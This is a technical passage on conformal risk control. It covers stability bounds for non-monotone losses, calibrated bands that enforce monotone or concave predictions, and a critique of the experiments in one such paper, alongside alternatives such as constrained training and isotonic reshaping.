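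Angelopoulos proves several bounds on β, including one for losses that change by at most L times the change in λ. If the average loss crosses α with a slope of at least s, and doesn't come close to α at any less cautious setting, then β is at most L/(s(n + 1)). With L = 2, s = 1 and n = 99, the bound is 0.02. These conditions exclude cases in which two very different settings both have an average loss near α, where removing one point could move the choice from one to the other.

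For a classifier that may withhold answers, the bound is

β ≤ 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K]/(n + 1)

K is the largest number of places the chosen threshold moves in the ordered list of confidence values when the user removes one point. With α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, an average K of 3 gives a bound of about 0.005. K tends to be small if the classifier is usually less confident when it is wrong.

In the experiments, Angelopoulos estimated β with the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the calibration set with replacement, computes the difference between the two averages on each, and takes the mean. The corrected method then uses α minus this estimate as its limit. No one has yet proved that the bootstrap estimate is large enough, so the method with an estimated β lacks the strict guarantee that the theorem would give for a known β.

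The first experiment used a ResNet-152 image classifier with 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet and aimed for 90% accuracy on the images the classifier answered. The estimate of β was 0.006. Over 100 random splits of the data, accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test with δ = 0.1 was much more conservative, and its results varied more.

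The second experiment used 500 polyp images and limited the share of marked pixels that were not part of a polyp. This loss can rise or fall as the threshold changes, but it usually does so smoothly. The estimate of β was 0.00007, and the results with and without the correction were almost identical. Learn then Test was again more cautious, partly because it gives a high-probability guarantee, so the comparison doesn't show that it is less efficient at the same task. Angelopoulos also applied the stability approach to a different kind of goal, removing average bias from recidivism predictions.

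### Bounds for a finite list of settings

A user who does not want to rely on an estimate of β can use a bound that holds for every bounded loss. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, consider a list of m settings fixed in advance. If the data are independent, the losses lie between 0 and B, and the last setting has a true risk of at most α, the ordinary rule has an expected loss of at most α + D, where

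D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m)))

To bring the expected loss back down to α, the user runs the rule with the limit α − D. This requires the last setting to have a true risk of at most α − D.

For m = 100 and B = 1, the excess D is 0.056 with 1,000 calibration points, 0.018 with 10,000 and 0.006 with 100,000. With 1,000 points, doubling the number of settings to 200 raises D only to 0.061. With 99 points, D is about 0.18, so the correction cannot be applied at α = 0.1.

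We can also use the formula to see when the example with random losses is dangerous. A setting with a true risk of 0.5 can easily look safe on nine points. With 99 points and α = 0.2, it would need at most 19 losses to look safe, but the expected number is 49.5. The probability that any of the 100 settings has so few losses is below one in a million. The danger grows only logarithmically with the number of settings.

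Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that, for some distributions, the excess of the ordinary rule is of order √(ln(m)/n), so no better analysis of the same rule can remove this term for all bounded losses. Particular losses can behave much better. With 1,000 calibration points and α = 0.1, the general bound for 100 settings would require lowering the limit to 0.044, while Angelopoulos's estimate of β for ImageNet would require lowering it only to 0.094. The general bound is proven for any bounded loss, while the ImageNet figure depends on an estimate for one classifier and dataset.

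### A uniform improvement

Even for monotone losses, conformal risk control often leaves part of the allowed loss unused. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to use that unused part without losing the guarantee.

A rule that ignores the order of its data is valid, meaning it keeps the expected loss at or below α for every exchangeable distribution, exactly when its leave-one-out losses on any n + 1 points add up to at most (n + 1)α. Each of these losses comes from applying the rule to n of the points and measuring the loss on the point left out. If the total exceeded (n + 1)α for some set of points, putting those points in random order would give an exchangeable distribution with an expected loss above α.

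When the total is below (n + 1)α, the difference is unused budget. Bai and Ramdas divide it equally among the n + 1 points and lower λ as far as the larger allowances permit. The new total is still at most (n + 1)α, so the new rule is valid. It never chooses a more cautious setting than the old one.

The smallest example has two types of point, H with loss 1 − λ and L with loss (1 − λ)/2. Let n = 2 and α = 0.5, so the losses on any three points may total at most 1.5. If both calibration points are of type L, ordinary conformal risk control gives λ = 0.5. An earlier refinement replaces B with the largest loss possible at each λ, here 1 − λ, and gives λ = 0.25. If there is one calibration point of each type, the refinement gives λ = 0.4.

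To improve on 0.25, consider what happens if the new point is of type H:

1. If H is left out, the other two points are both L, so λ = 0.25 and the loss on H is 0.75.
2. If either L is left out, the other two points are one H and one L, so λ = 0.4 and the loss on L is 0.3.
3. The total is 0.75 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.35, which leaves 0.15 unused, or 0.05 per point.
4. The loss on H may therefore rise from 0.75 to 0.80, which allows λ = 0.20.

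If the new point is of type L, the same calculation allows λ to fall to 0, so H determines the choice and the improved rule uses 0.20. Repeating the process brings λ down towards 0.125. For convex losses and a continuous range of settings, the process approaches a rule that cannot be made less cautious on one calibration set without becoming more cautious on another or breaking the guarantee. There may be several such rules, and choosing the lowest of their settings for each calibration set can break the guarantee.

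Bai and Ramdas tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 labels in groups of five. The classifier could answer with one label, a group or all 100 labels. With 50 calibration images and α = 0.15, ordinary conformal risk control had an average loss of 0.142 and gave an average of 10.8 labels per image. One round of improvement reduced the average number of labels only to 10.6. After 500 rounds it was 8.9, and the loss was 0.150, just below the limit. The 500 rounds took up to about 140 milliseconds per image. However, the method has to check every possible outcome for the new point, which is harder when there are infinitely many.

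The gain is largest for small calibration sets. Under the conditions of the lower bound, ordinary conformal risk control is within 2B/(n + 1) of the limit, so with 99 points and B = 1 the improvement can raise the expected loss by at most 0.02. For a yes-or-no loss with a continuous score, there is no gain when (n + 1)α is a whole number. For example, with 99 calibration points and α = 0.1, exactly ten of any 100 points have a loss of 1 when left out, so the expected loss already equals the limit. A tester's verdict is a yes-or-no loss, so at these values its expected loss can be below the limit only if some of the tester's scores are tied. Scores are tied when the tester accepts the model's own predictions on many draws without any widening.

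## From a property test to a guaranteed prediction band

Overman and colleagues start by putting an interval around each prediction of the finished model f, with separate widths below and above it:

F(x) = [f(x) − λ⁻, f(x) + λ⁺]

The method then runs the tester on each calibration record and counts a rejection as a loss of 1. It uses conformal risk control to choose the widths λ⁻ and λ⁺ so that the tester rejects on the next record with probability at most α. When both widths are zero, the band is the model's predictions. Raising either width only adds outputs to the band, so a tester that accepts one band also accepts a wider one on the same inputs, and the loss never rises.

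### The size of a violation

The tester for decreasing functions rejects if the whole interval at the smaller feature value x₁ lies below the interval at the larger value x₂:

f(x₁) + λ⁺ < f(x₂) − λ⁻

Moving the widths to one side gives

f(x₂) − f(x₁) > λ⁻ + λ⁺

The left side is the rise in the model's prediction, and the right side is the total width of the band. The testers for the other two properties simplify in the same way. Each of them rejects exactly when the following quantity is larger than λ⁻ + λ⁺:

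| Property | Size of the violation (0 if negative) |
|---|---|
| Constant in one feature | Gap between the two predictions |
| Decreasing in one feature | f(x₂) − f(x₁) |
| Concave, as printed in the paper | f(mid) − [w·f(left) + (1 − w)·f(right)] |
| Concave, with the inequality corrected | [w·f(left) + (1 − w)·f(right)] − f(mid) |

A user can therefore draw the inputs once for each record, write down the size of the violation and choose the width afterwards.

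### Calibration on nine patients

Bates and colleagues note that calibrating a yes-or-no loss on average is a form of split conformal prediction. The size of the violation replaces the prediction error from the hospital-stay example.

Suppose a user tests whether predicted survival falls with tumour stage, draws two stages for each of nine patients and gets these predictions:

| Patient | Stages | Prediction at lower stage | Prediction at higher stage | Size of violation |
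|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 5 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| C | 4 and 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| D | 3 and 8 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0 |
| E | 2 and 3 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| F | 6 and 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| G | 1 and 9 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0 |
| H | 5 and 6 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| I | 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

With α = 0.2, (n + 1)(1 − α) = 8, so the total width is the eighth smallest violation, 0.06. If the user splits this width equally above and below each prediction, patient F's intervals run from 0.44 to 0.50 and from 0.50 to 0.56. They touch at 0.50, so a function that equals 0.50 at both stages fits within them. Patient I's intervals run from 0.67 to 0.73 and from 0.76 to 0.82, and the tester still rejects. Conformal risk control allows this one rejection because (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, which does not exceed α.

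A limit of α = 0.1 would require a width of 0.09. At α = 0.6 the width would be the fourth smallest violation, which is 0, even though the model breaks the rule for five of the nine patients. The width can also be 0 at realistic limits. If a model breaks the rule on 3% of pairs and α is 0.05, calibration on a large dataset will usually leave the predictions unchanged.

The guarantee also requires the largest setting the user considers to be wide enough that the tester accepts every pair. For survival chances, a total width of 1 is always enough.

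### The split between the two widths

The nine patients determine only the sum of the two widths, 0.06. Widths of 0.03 and 0.03 give the same verdicts and the same distance from the property as widths of 0 and 0.06. This is because changing the split moves the whole band up or down by a constant, and a decreasing, constant or concave function keeps that property when it is moved this way.

Overman and colleagues introduced separate widths because a model may systematically predict too high or too low. But the losses for these three properties do not use the recorded outcomes, so calibration cannot detect such an error. For a model of a power plant, Overman and colleagues report an average λ⁺ of 0.51 and an average λ⁻ of 0.76 at α = 0.1. The calibration losses determine only the total of 1.27, and the split between the two widths depends on how the search chose among equally good pairs. Equal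 widths are a reasonable default because they minimise the largest distance from a prediction to either end of its interval.

To choose several parameters at once, Overman and colleagues extend conformal risk control as follows:

1. Find all the settings that meet the usual calibration condition.
2. Keep those in which no parameter can be lowered without breaking the condition.
3. Among these, choose the setting with the smallest value of a function g that increases with every parameter. They use the sum.

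Overman and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays below α if no loss ever rises as g increases. This condition is strong because it forces any two settings with the same value of g to have equal losses, since neither can have a larger loss than the other. The loss then depends on the parameters only through g, and the procedure is the ordinary one-parameter rule with g in place of λ. Overman and colleagues say that the result is not new and follows almost directly from the original proof.

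The three testers meet the condition because their losses depend only on the sum. The tester for a ceiling on drug doses doesn't meet it, because it rejects when f(x) − λ⁻ is above the ceiling, so lowering λ⁻ can cause a rejection even if λ⁺ rises by more. Here the user can set λ⁺ to zero and calibrate λ⁻ alone.

If two parameters both matter, the user can fix their ratio in advance, which again leaves one number to calibrate, or use a method that does not need a single ordered parameter. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to set the single threshold that limits invented content. To limit omissions, it has to choose from a two-dimensional grid, so it uses Learn then Test with a fixed order of tests. Angelopoulos's stability theorem also covers several parameters.

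### The main theorem

Calibration limits how often the tester rejects, but the user wants to know how far the band is from the property. The main theorem of Overman and colleagues connects the two through the detection probability ρ. For any ε with ρ(ε) > α,

P(the band's distance from the property is greater than ε) ≤ α/ρ(ε)

The probability is over calibration sets. The proof is short:

1. Let r be the probability that a new test rejects the calibrated band. This rejection rate varies from one calibration set to another, and conformal risk control ensures that its average is at most α.
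2. If the band's distance is greater than ε, then r is at least ρ(ε), by the definition of the detection probability.
3. The probability of a distance greater than ε is therefore at most the probability that r ≥ ρ(ε).
4. Since r is never negative, its average is at least ρ(ε) × P(r ≥ ρ(ε)). Dividing by ρ(ε) gives P(r ≥ ρ(ε)) ≤ α/ρ(ε).

Step 4 is Markov's inequality. If the rejection rate averages 0.05, for example, it can reach 0.5 for at most a tenth of calibration sets, because otherwise those sets alone would push the average above 0.05.

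A detection probability of ε² is correct for the property of being constant in one feature. With α = 0.05, the theorem then gives these limits:

| Distance ε | Detection probability ε² | Limit on the probability of a greater distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | None (5) |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | None (1.25) |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

When ε is below √0.05, or about 0.22, the limit exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. A user with this α therefore cannot rule out that every constant function falls outside the band on a fifth of the inputs. For decreasing functions of a feature with ten values, such as tumour stage, the detection probability is 2ε²/9, as derived earlier, so the theorem guarantees nothing when ε is below about 0.47.

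Overman and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a band calibrated at α = 0.05. The band contains a decreasing function on 97.5% of the feature's range, and they compare this share with 1 − α. But the theorem does not imply that the share will be at least 1 − α. For a distance of 0.025, even a detection probability of ε² would give a limit of 80.

### Repeated tests

When ρ(ε) is too small, Overman and colleagues propose rejecting if any of k runs on independent samples rejects. This raises the detection probability to

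ρ′(ε) = 1 − (1 − ρ(ε))ᵏ

Each calibration point is now a batch of k records, so n records give only n/k points, rounded down. A batch's score is the largest violation in it.

When ε = 0.2, ρ is 0.04 and the theorem was vacuous at α = 0.05. With k = 17, the detection probability rises to 0.50 and the limit falls to 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. With 1,999 records, the user can form 117 batches, and conformal risk control allows the test to reject at most four of them.

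Each record in a batch has to come from a different patient. Seventeen tests on one patient are not independent, and if only a few patients have violations, all 17 will usually miss them.

A user can do at least as well by keeping single tests and dividing α by k, which here gives α = 0.05/17, or about 0.0029. With 1,999 single tests, conformal risk control again allows four rejections, so the band has nearly the same width. The theorem's limit falls from 0.10 to 0.0029/0.04 = 0.07. Single tests never give a weaker limit, because 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ is at most kρ. Batches need only slightly less data. With k = 17 and α = 0.05, the smallest usable dataset has 323 records for batches and 339 for single tests.

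### A sharper limit for independent tests

Markov's inequality uses only the average of r, so its bound must also hold when the rejection rate is zero for most calibration sets and very high for the rest. This cannot happen when the tests are independent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the corresponding point about coverage, where the tail of the Beta distribution determines how often a user gets a bad calibration set.

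Let b be the number of calibration tests that conformal risk control allows to reject, which is (n + 1)α rounded down, minus 1. For independent tests,

P(the band's distance is greater than ε) ≤ P(Binomial(n, ρ(ε)) ≤ b)

To see why, suppose for simplicity that the rejection rate changes continuously with the total width. Let t\* be the width at which a new test rejects with probability exactly ρ(ε).

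1. If the calibrated band is at distance greater than ε, its rejection rate is at least ρ(ε), so its width is at most t\*.
2. At most b calibration violations are larger than the calibrated width, so at most b are larger than t\*.
3. Each violation is larger than t\* with probability ρ(ε), independently of the others. The number of such violations therefore has a binomial distribution.

The right side also equals the probability that a Beta(b + 1, n − b) variable is at least ρ(ε). This Beta distribution is the one given earlier for the deployed risk. The binomial form for split conformal prediction comes from *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012), which also showed that it is exact when the scores are continuous.

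The improvement can be very large. With n = 1,999 and α = 0.005, b is 9. If ρ(ε) = 0.01, then for a band at distance greater than ε we would expect about 20 violations larger than its width, and the probability of nine or fewer is about 0.005. The theorem gives 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, a hundred times as large. The looser version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which Vovk and the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues also give, yields e^(−2 × 1,999 × 0.005²), or about 0.90.

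We can also start from the failure probability the user will accept, say 5%, again with ρ(ε) = 0.01 and 1,999 tests. Under the theorem, α must be 0.0005, which allows no rejections, so the width must equal the largest violation in the calibration set. The binomial calculation allows 12 rejections, so the width can be the 13th largest violation. If a few patients have extreme violations, the binomial band may be much narrower.

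The sharper binomial limit does not help with distances whose detection probability is below α. With 1,999 tests, α = 0.05 and ρ = ε², it shows that the probability of a distance greater than 0.25 is at most about 0.01, compared with 0.8 from the theorem. For distances greater than 0.2, the limit is about 0.98, because a band at distance 0.2 may be rejected only 4% of the time and calibration aims for a rejection rate near 5%. To rule out smaller distances, the user has to lower α or find a better tester.

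### Drawing the test values from separate data

The binomial calculation requires the tests to be independent, and they may not be even if the patients are. Overman and colleagues' tester draws the second value of the feature from the empirical distribution of the calibration set, so each test depends on the stages of other patients in the set.

Suppose that 1% of patients are at a certain disease stage and that the model breaks the rule only for them. A calibration set of 99 patients has a 37% chance of containing no patient at that stage. If it contains none, no test that draws from it can reveal the problem.

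This choice of distribution also conflicts with the theorem's assumption that the calibration data are independent draws from it, because a dataset is not a set of independent draws from its own empirical distribution.

Taking the test values from elsewhere solves both problems. The user can draw them from the training data or, for tumour stage, from a fixed list of the ten stages. Each test then depends only on its own patient and random draws. The distance now refers to new patients combined with values from the chosen list, so stages missing from the list do not affect it.

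A user with too little data to set some aside can use a rule by Angelopoulos and colleagues for losses that involve several points from the same set. Each test involves three patients, one who supplies the fixed features and two who supply the stages. The user averages the loss over all groups of three in the calibration set. The rule then assigns a loss of B to every group that includes at least one of three new patients. For B = 1, this adds 0.0865 to the left side of the calibration condition when n = 99, compared with 0.01 for ordinary conformal risk control. With 1,999 patients the figures are 0.0045 and 0.0005, so reusing the data is practical mainly when α is not very small.

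This rule limits only the expected loss. Bates and colleagues studied high-probability guarantees for a similar problem, in which a model ranks two items and the loss depends on both. They found that standard bounds still hold for losses on pairs, but with an effective sample size of n/2.

### Decreasing functions

The theorem is correct for any valid detection probability, but the ε² that Overman and colleagues claim for decreasing functions is not valid. In the earlier counterexample, a list of 100 predictions at distance 0.5, the detection probability is only 1%.

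With 99 independent tests and α = 0.05, conformal risk control allows four rejections. The model's own predictions pass this check with probability 99.7%, and when they do, the band has zero width and a distance of 0.5. A user applying ρ = ε² would conclude that the probability of a distance greater than 0.49 is at most 0.05/0.49², or about 0.21.

The limit on the rejection rate holds even without a valid ρ. For a new patient and two randomly drawn stages, the probability that the prediction rises by more than the band's total width is at most α, averaged over calibration sets. The Beta distribution of the rate does not depend on ρ either. With 1,999 independent tests and α = 0.005, the rate of violating pairs exceeds 0.01 for at most about 0.5% of calibration sets. These results limit how often violations larger than the width occur, but not how many predictions would have to change to remove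 them all.

If the feature has few values, the user can build a better tester by querying the model at all ten stages for each patient and recording the largest rise from any stage to a later one. As shown earlier, a decreasing function fits inside a patient's band exactly when this rise is no larger than the band's total width. The new tester therefore rejects if no decreasing function fits inside the patient's band.

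This tester has a detection probability of at least ε. For every patient it accepts, some decreasing function stays inside the band at all ten stages. The best function overall therefore leaves the band only for rejected patients, so the distance is at most the share of patients the tester rejects. If the distance is greater than ε, so is the rejection rate.

With 1,999 patients and α = 0.005, the probability of a distance greater than 0.01 is then at most about 0.005. For a property with ρ = ε², the same bound covers only distances greater than 0.1. Checking every stage takes ten queries per patient instead of two, but no more patients. The band will usually be wider, because a patient's largest rise is at least as large as the rise between two random stages. The same approach works for constant functions, and for concave ones if the user checks every set of three values.

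### Predictions and outcomes

Calibration doesn't change the model's predictions, so a doctor who reads the centre of each interval will see predicted survival rise with stage, as it did in the original model.

To get predictions that obey the rule, the user needs a further step, which is to average two numbers at each stage. These are the lowest prediction at that stage or any earlier one and the highest prediction at that stage or any later one. Neither number can rise from one stage to the next, so their average cannot either. For predictions of 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70, the result is 0.90, 0.825, 0.825 and 0.70. No prediction changes by more than half of the patient's largest rise.

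This correction requires querying the model at every stage but needs no calibration data. It works for every patient, including those the tester rejects. For a user who can make these queries, the calibrated band is useful mainly for bounding in advance how large the corrections will be for most new patients.

The band is also not guaranteed to contain the true outcome. The losses for constant, decreasing and concave functions do not depend on the outcomes, so a model can be badly wrong and still need no widening. For example, a model that predicts a hospital stay of zero days for everyone satisfies the rule that the predicted stay must not fall with age. Its band therefore has zero width and excludes the true length of every stay longer than zero days.

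A user who needs both guarantees can calibrate the half-width twice, once from the sizes of the violations and once from the prediction errors. Using the larger value keeps both expected losses within their limits.

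## Experiments on monotone and concave predictions

Overman and colleagues tested the method on public datasets, where they could also train a model to satisfy the required rule and compare the results. They chose one feature and one rule for each dataset. The predicted output of a power plant must not rise with exhaust vacuum, which is known to reduce the turbine's efficiency. The predicted age of an abalone, a kind of sea snail, must not fall as its shell weight increases. The predicted strength of concrete must not fall as its cement content increases.

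The experiments split each dataset at random into 70% for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. One XGBoost model was trained on the training data without constraints, and the calibration data determined the width of the band around its predictions. A second model was trained on the training and calibration data together and had to obey the rule during training. Both models used default settings. The power plant results are averages over 30 random splits, and the other results are averages over 10.

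| Model | Power plant: violation rate | Squared error | Abalone: violation rate | Squared error | Concrete: violation rate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.75 | 10.19 | 0.58 | 5.41 | 0.47 | 24.15 |
| Corrected, α = 0.1 | 0.10 | 10.47 | 0.09 | 5.46 | 0.07 | 24.18 |
| Corrected, α = 0.05 | 0.05 | 11.42 | 0.04 | 5.63 | 0.04 | 24.37 |
| Corrected, α = 0.01 | 0.01 | 14.46 | 0.01 | 6.67 | 0.004 | 25.45 |
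| Constrained in training | 0 | 16.21 | 0 | 5.45 | 0 | 22.44 |

Violation rates fell to or below the limit on all three datasets. For the power plant, the band's total width averaged 1.27 at α = 0.1, 2.70 at 0.05 and 5.72 at 0.01. For comparison, the model's typical error is about 3.2 (the square root of 10.19).

The Concrete dataset shows the effect of a small calibration set, which has about 154 of the 1,030 records. At α = 0.01, conformal risk control allows no rejections with so few records, so the band must be as wide as the largest violation in the calibration set. Its average width rises from 0.56 at α = 0.05 to 3.08 at α = 0.01.

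### From a band to single predictions

Squared error requires a single prediction at each point, so Overman and colleagues had to choose one from the band. For a decreasing rule, they add λ⁺ to the model's predictions at the lowest values of the feature, subtract λ⁻ at the highest, and shift gradually from one adjustment to the other in between. Across the feature's range, this adds a decrease equal to the total width of the band.

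The tilt doesn't make the predictions obey the rule. For the patient whose predicted survival at four successive stages is 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70, a band extending 0.025 above and below the predictions contains a decreasing function. Tilting the predictions by the same widths gives about 0.925, 0.808, 0.842 and 0.675, which still rise between the second and third stages. The tilt spreads a total change of 0.05 evenly over three steps, so it removes only a third of the original 0.05 rise. Removing all of it would require a band three times as wide.

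The main theorem covers the band but not these tilted predictions. The violation rates in the table follow α so closely that they are almost certainly those of the band, while the squared errors are those of the tilted predictions. A user who deployed the tilted predictions would get the reported squared error but could see more violations than the table shows.

The tilt also moves predictions that were already in the right order, which helps explain why accuracy falls as the limit gets stricter. On the power plant data, each reduction in α roughly doubled the width of the band. The added squared error roughly quadrupled each time, from 0.28 to 1.23 to 4.27, as we would expect if the shifts grow in proportion to the width.

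The violation rates before correction are harder to interpret. If a model's predictions had no trend in a feature, a random pair of values would break the rule at most about half the time. A rate of 0.75 would mean that predicted output usually rises with exhaust vacuum. The rate of 0.58 for abalone would mean that predicted age usually falls as shell weight increases, yet a model whose predictions could not fall this way was about equally accurate. The experiments may have drawn several pairs per record and counted a rejection if any pair failed, but the paper does not say so. It is safer to treat the 0.75 as a baseline for the corrected rates than as the share of pairs that break the rule.

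### Comparison with the constrained models

On the power plant data, the corrected predictions had a lower squared error than the constrained model at every α. Overman and colleagues call this result fortuitous and unexpected. The unconstrained model was even more accurate, so the result is not evidence that the correction improves accuracy. The corrected predictions keep most of the unconstrained model's accuracy because they don't have to satisfy the rule fully.

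The constrained model's error of 16.21 is more surprising, since it is 59% above the unconstrained model's despite the extra training data. The rule may conflict with the data. Exhaust vacuum may lower output overall, but the relationship in the records could differ when the other features stay fixed. Satisfying the rule would then reduce the model's accuracy, as in a structural conflict.

The software is another possible cause. According to XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*, two of the program's tree-building methods can produce unnecessarily shallow trees when constraints are used. The effect of such details can be small. In *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) improved how LightGBM, a similar program, enforces constraints, which lowered the loss on one standard dataset by up to 1%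 early in training and by about 0.1% at its best point. The constrained models for abalone and concrete also did not lose much accuracy, which makes a general software problem less likely, but the experiments do not settle the cause.

On abalone, the constrained model was nearly as accurate as the unconstrained one and had no violations. Correcting the unconstrained model to α = 0.01 raised its error to 6.67, compared with 5.45 for the constrained model. On concrete, the constrained model was the most accurate, but it was trained on about 875 records and the unconstrained model on 721. Since Overman and colleagues did not train an unconstrained model on the larger set, the advantage may come from the additional data rather than the constraint.

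### Bicycle rentals and the plotted band

For concavity, Overman and colleagues used 8,760 records of bicycle rentals in Seoul and required predicted rentals to be concave in temperature. The violation rate fell from 0.54 to 0.11, 0.06 and 0.02 at the three limits, slightly above each limit but within the reported variation. The mean absolute error rose from 94.1 to 99.6, 106.4 and 122.4. They did not compare these results with a model trained to be concave.

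These results may not concern concavity, because the printed test checks for convexity. If the code matches the paper, the violation rates show how often the band ruled out a convex function. However, the conversion to single predictions suggests that concavity was intended. It adds nothing at the lowest and highest temperatures and the most where predicted rentals peak, which makes the curve more like a hill. The published figures do not show which test the code used.

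The widths are also unstable. At α = 0.1, λ⁺ averaged 15.9 with a reported variation of 19.6, which is larger than the average even though a width cannot be negative. The search may have split similar totals very differently across runs.

The distance in the theorem counts violations for individual records, but the plotted band's curve shows the model's average prediction at each value of the feature, like the curves that Vallon and colleagues plotted for tumour stage. Such an average can hide individual violations, which is another reason why the band that contains a decreasing function over 97.5% of the feature's range illustrates more than the theorem proves.

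### Training with the constraint

Anyone who has the data and can retrain the model can enforce a decreasing rule directly. The tree-building program rejects any split on tumour stage that would give later stages a higher predicted survival, and it keeps splits further down the tree consistent with this order. Every tree then obeys the rule, and so does their sum. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a study of credit-risk models, describes such constraints in XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. All three apply them only to numerical features, so in the prostate cancer study Vallon and colleagues coded the ten tumour stages as the numbers 0 to 9.

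In their main comparison, the models were equally accurate with and without the constraints. To see whether this depended on the amount of data, they trained both kinds of model on 18 sizes of training set, from 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random sets of each size. The constrained models were more accurate with 100 or 200 patients, and there was no clear difference with more. The gap between the two models' predictions shrank as the training sets grew, but levelled off above zero within this range.

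They then reversed the rule, forcing predicted survival to rise with all nine features. These models were significantly less accurate at every size. Constraints can therefore reduce accuracy on this data, and the original ones avoided this because the doctors' knowledge was reliable.

Vallon and colleagues also asked whether doctors could recognise the better model from individual predictions. Six clinicians each compared the two models on 36 patients. For each patient, they saw two charts of the five features that contributed most to each model's prediction, calculated with SHAP. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), no better than chance. The odds of choosing it rose by about 34% for each unit of difference between the models' explanations (p = 0.031).

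Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that doctors' feedback could help align such models. The overall result is less encouraging, although the models were trained on only 400 patients. A chart for one patient at one stage also can't show that the prediction would rise at a later stage, which is the fault a property test looks for.

The study did not use the conformal band and cites the earlier paper only for its result on biased labels. The band appears to have no published replication or later application.

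### Reshaping a finished model

A user who cannot retrain a model can still change its predictions so that they obey the rule exactly. Bonakdarpour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Rule Reshaping*, do this for one feature as follows:

1. Take a record and make copies of it in which the feature has each value observed in the data.
2. Get the model's prediction for every copy.
3. Find the sequence of numbers that obeys the rule with the smallest sum of squared changes to the predictions.
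4. Report the number for the record's own value.

Step 3 is called isotonic regression. For a decreasing rule, a fast algorithm replaces neighbouring predictions that are in the wrong order with their average, and repeats this until the sequence never rises. Other methods sort the predictions or use the midpoint formula from the previous section. For predictions of 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.85 at four successive stages, they give different results:

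| Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Sorting | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Midpoint formula | 0.825 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.075 |

None of these methods requires the true outcomes. Bonakdarpour and colleagues tested isotonic regression on random forests, which average many decision trees, and found almost no change in accuracy on four datasets. For 206,820 house sales, the average error was 2.594% of the price both before and after reshaping. For diabetes progression, the squared error rose from 3,209 to 3,210.

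Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *Shape-Enforcing Operators for Generic Point and Interval Estimators of Functions*, prove that sorting an estimate's values cannot increase its overall error if the true function is monotone. They also show that if a band contains the true function, sorting its lower ends and its upper ends gives a band that still contains it, because sorting keeps the higher of two curves higher and leaves a monotone true function unchanged. The new band is also no wider overall.

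In a simulation of children's heights by age, Chen and colleagues forced the estimated curve to be both rising and concave. With 500 children, the average largest error fell from 7.28 to 4.59 cm, and the share of bands that contained the whole true curve rose from 71% to 92%. With 37,623 children, the error fell only from 0.72 to 0.62 cm. The simulation was built so that the true curve had both properties. If a rule conflicts with the data, as it may for the power plant, reshaping can make predictions less accurate.

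Enforcing several rules at once is harder. Bonakdarpour and colleagues solve a separate problem for each record, so the predictions for two patients can still end up in the wrong order. Suppose predicted survival must not rise with stage or antigen level, and the model predicts 0.70 when both are low, 0.70 when only stage is high, 0.60 when only antigen is high and 0.80 when both are high. A patient with low values of both keeps the prediction of 0.70, because raising either one alone does not raise the prediction. For a patient with only a high stage, a higher antigen level would raise the prediction to 0.80, so the method moves this patient's prediction above 0.70. The patient with the higher stage now has the higher predicted survival, which breaks the rule for stage.

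Chen and colleagues avoid this by sorting the whole grid of feature values, first along one feature and then along the next. The grid quickly becomes too large. Nine features with five values each give almost two million combinations for every setting of the other features. A model trained with all nine constraints satisfies them everywhere without such a grid.

### Choosing a method

Training with the constraint is therefore the best choice for a developer who has the data, especially when there are several rules. For a hospital with a licensed model and a rule about one feature, reshaping is usually better than the band, because it gives single predictions that obey the rule for every patient. Reshaping takes ten queries per patient, one for each tumour stage.

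The band is useful when queries are expensive, because after calibration each new patient needs only one query. It can also help a hospital decide whether to license a model, since a wide band at a modest α suggests that large violations are common. The band can handle some rules that depend on the outcome, such as the rule that a model must never predict more than the actual value. Reshaping cannot enforce this rule for a new patient because the outcome is still unknown, but calibration on past outcomes can show how far below the prediction the band must extend.

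## Limits on bias across groups

Like marginal coverage, the limit on how often the tester rejects applies to the average over patients. At α = 0.05, if patients over 80 make up a tenth of the data, the tester can reject for half of them if it rejects for no one else, because 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. In general, the risk can be as high as α/p in a group that makes up a share p of the data.

In a simulation in *ReCIRC* (2026) with a target risk of 0.10 and noise that varied between inputs, ordinary conformal risk control had an average risk of 0.234 in the worst-off group. A corrected method lowered this to 0.113. Such corrections can have drawbacks, as on polyp images, where lowering the worst group's risk increased the average marked area by about 45%.

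### From a bias limit to a loss

A user can limit bias in at least three ways, and they differ in how well they suit conformal risk control.

The simplest limit on bias caps the expected loss within each group, E[L(λ) | group k] ≤ α. If the loss L never rises with λ, neither does its average within a group, so the usual conformal risk control rule for choosing λ applies to each group's own data.

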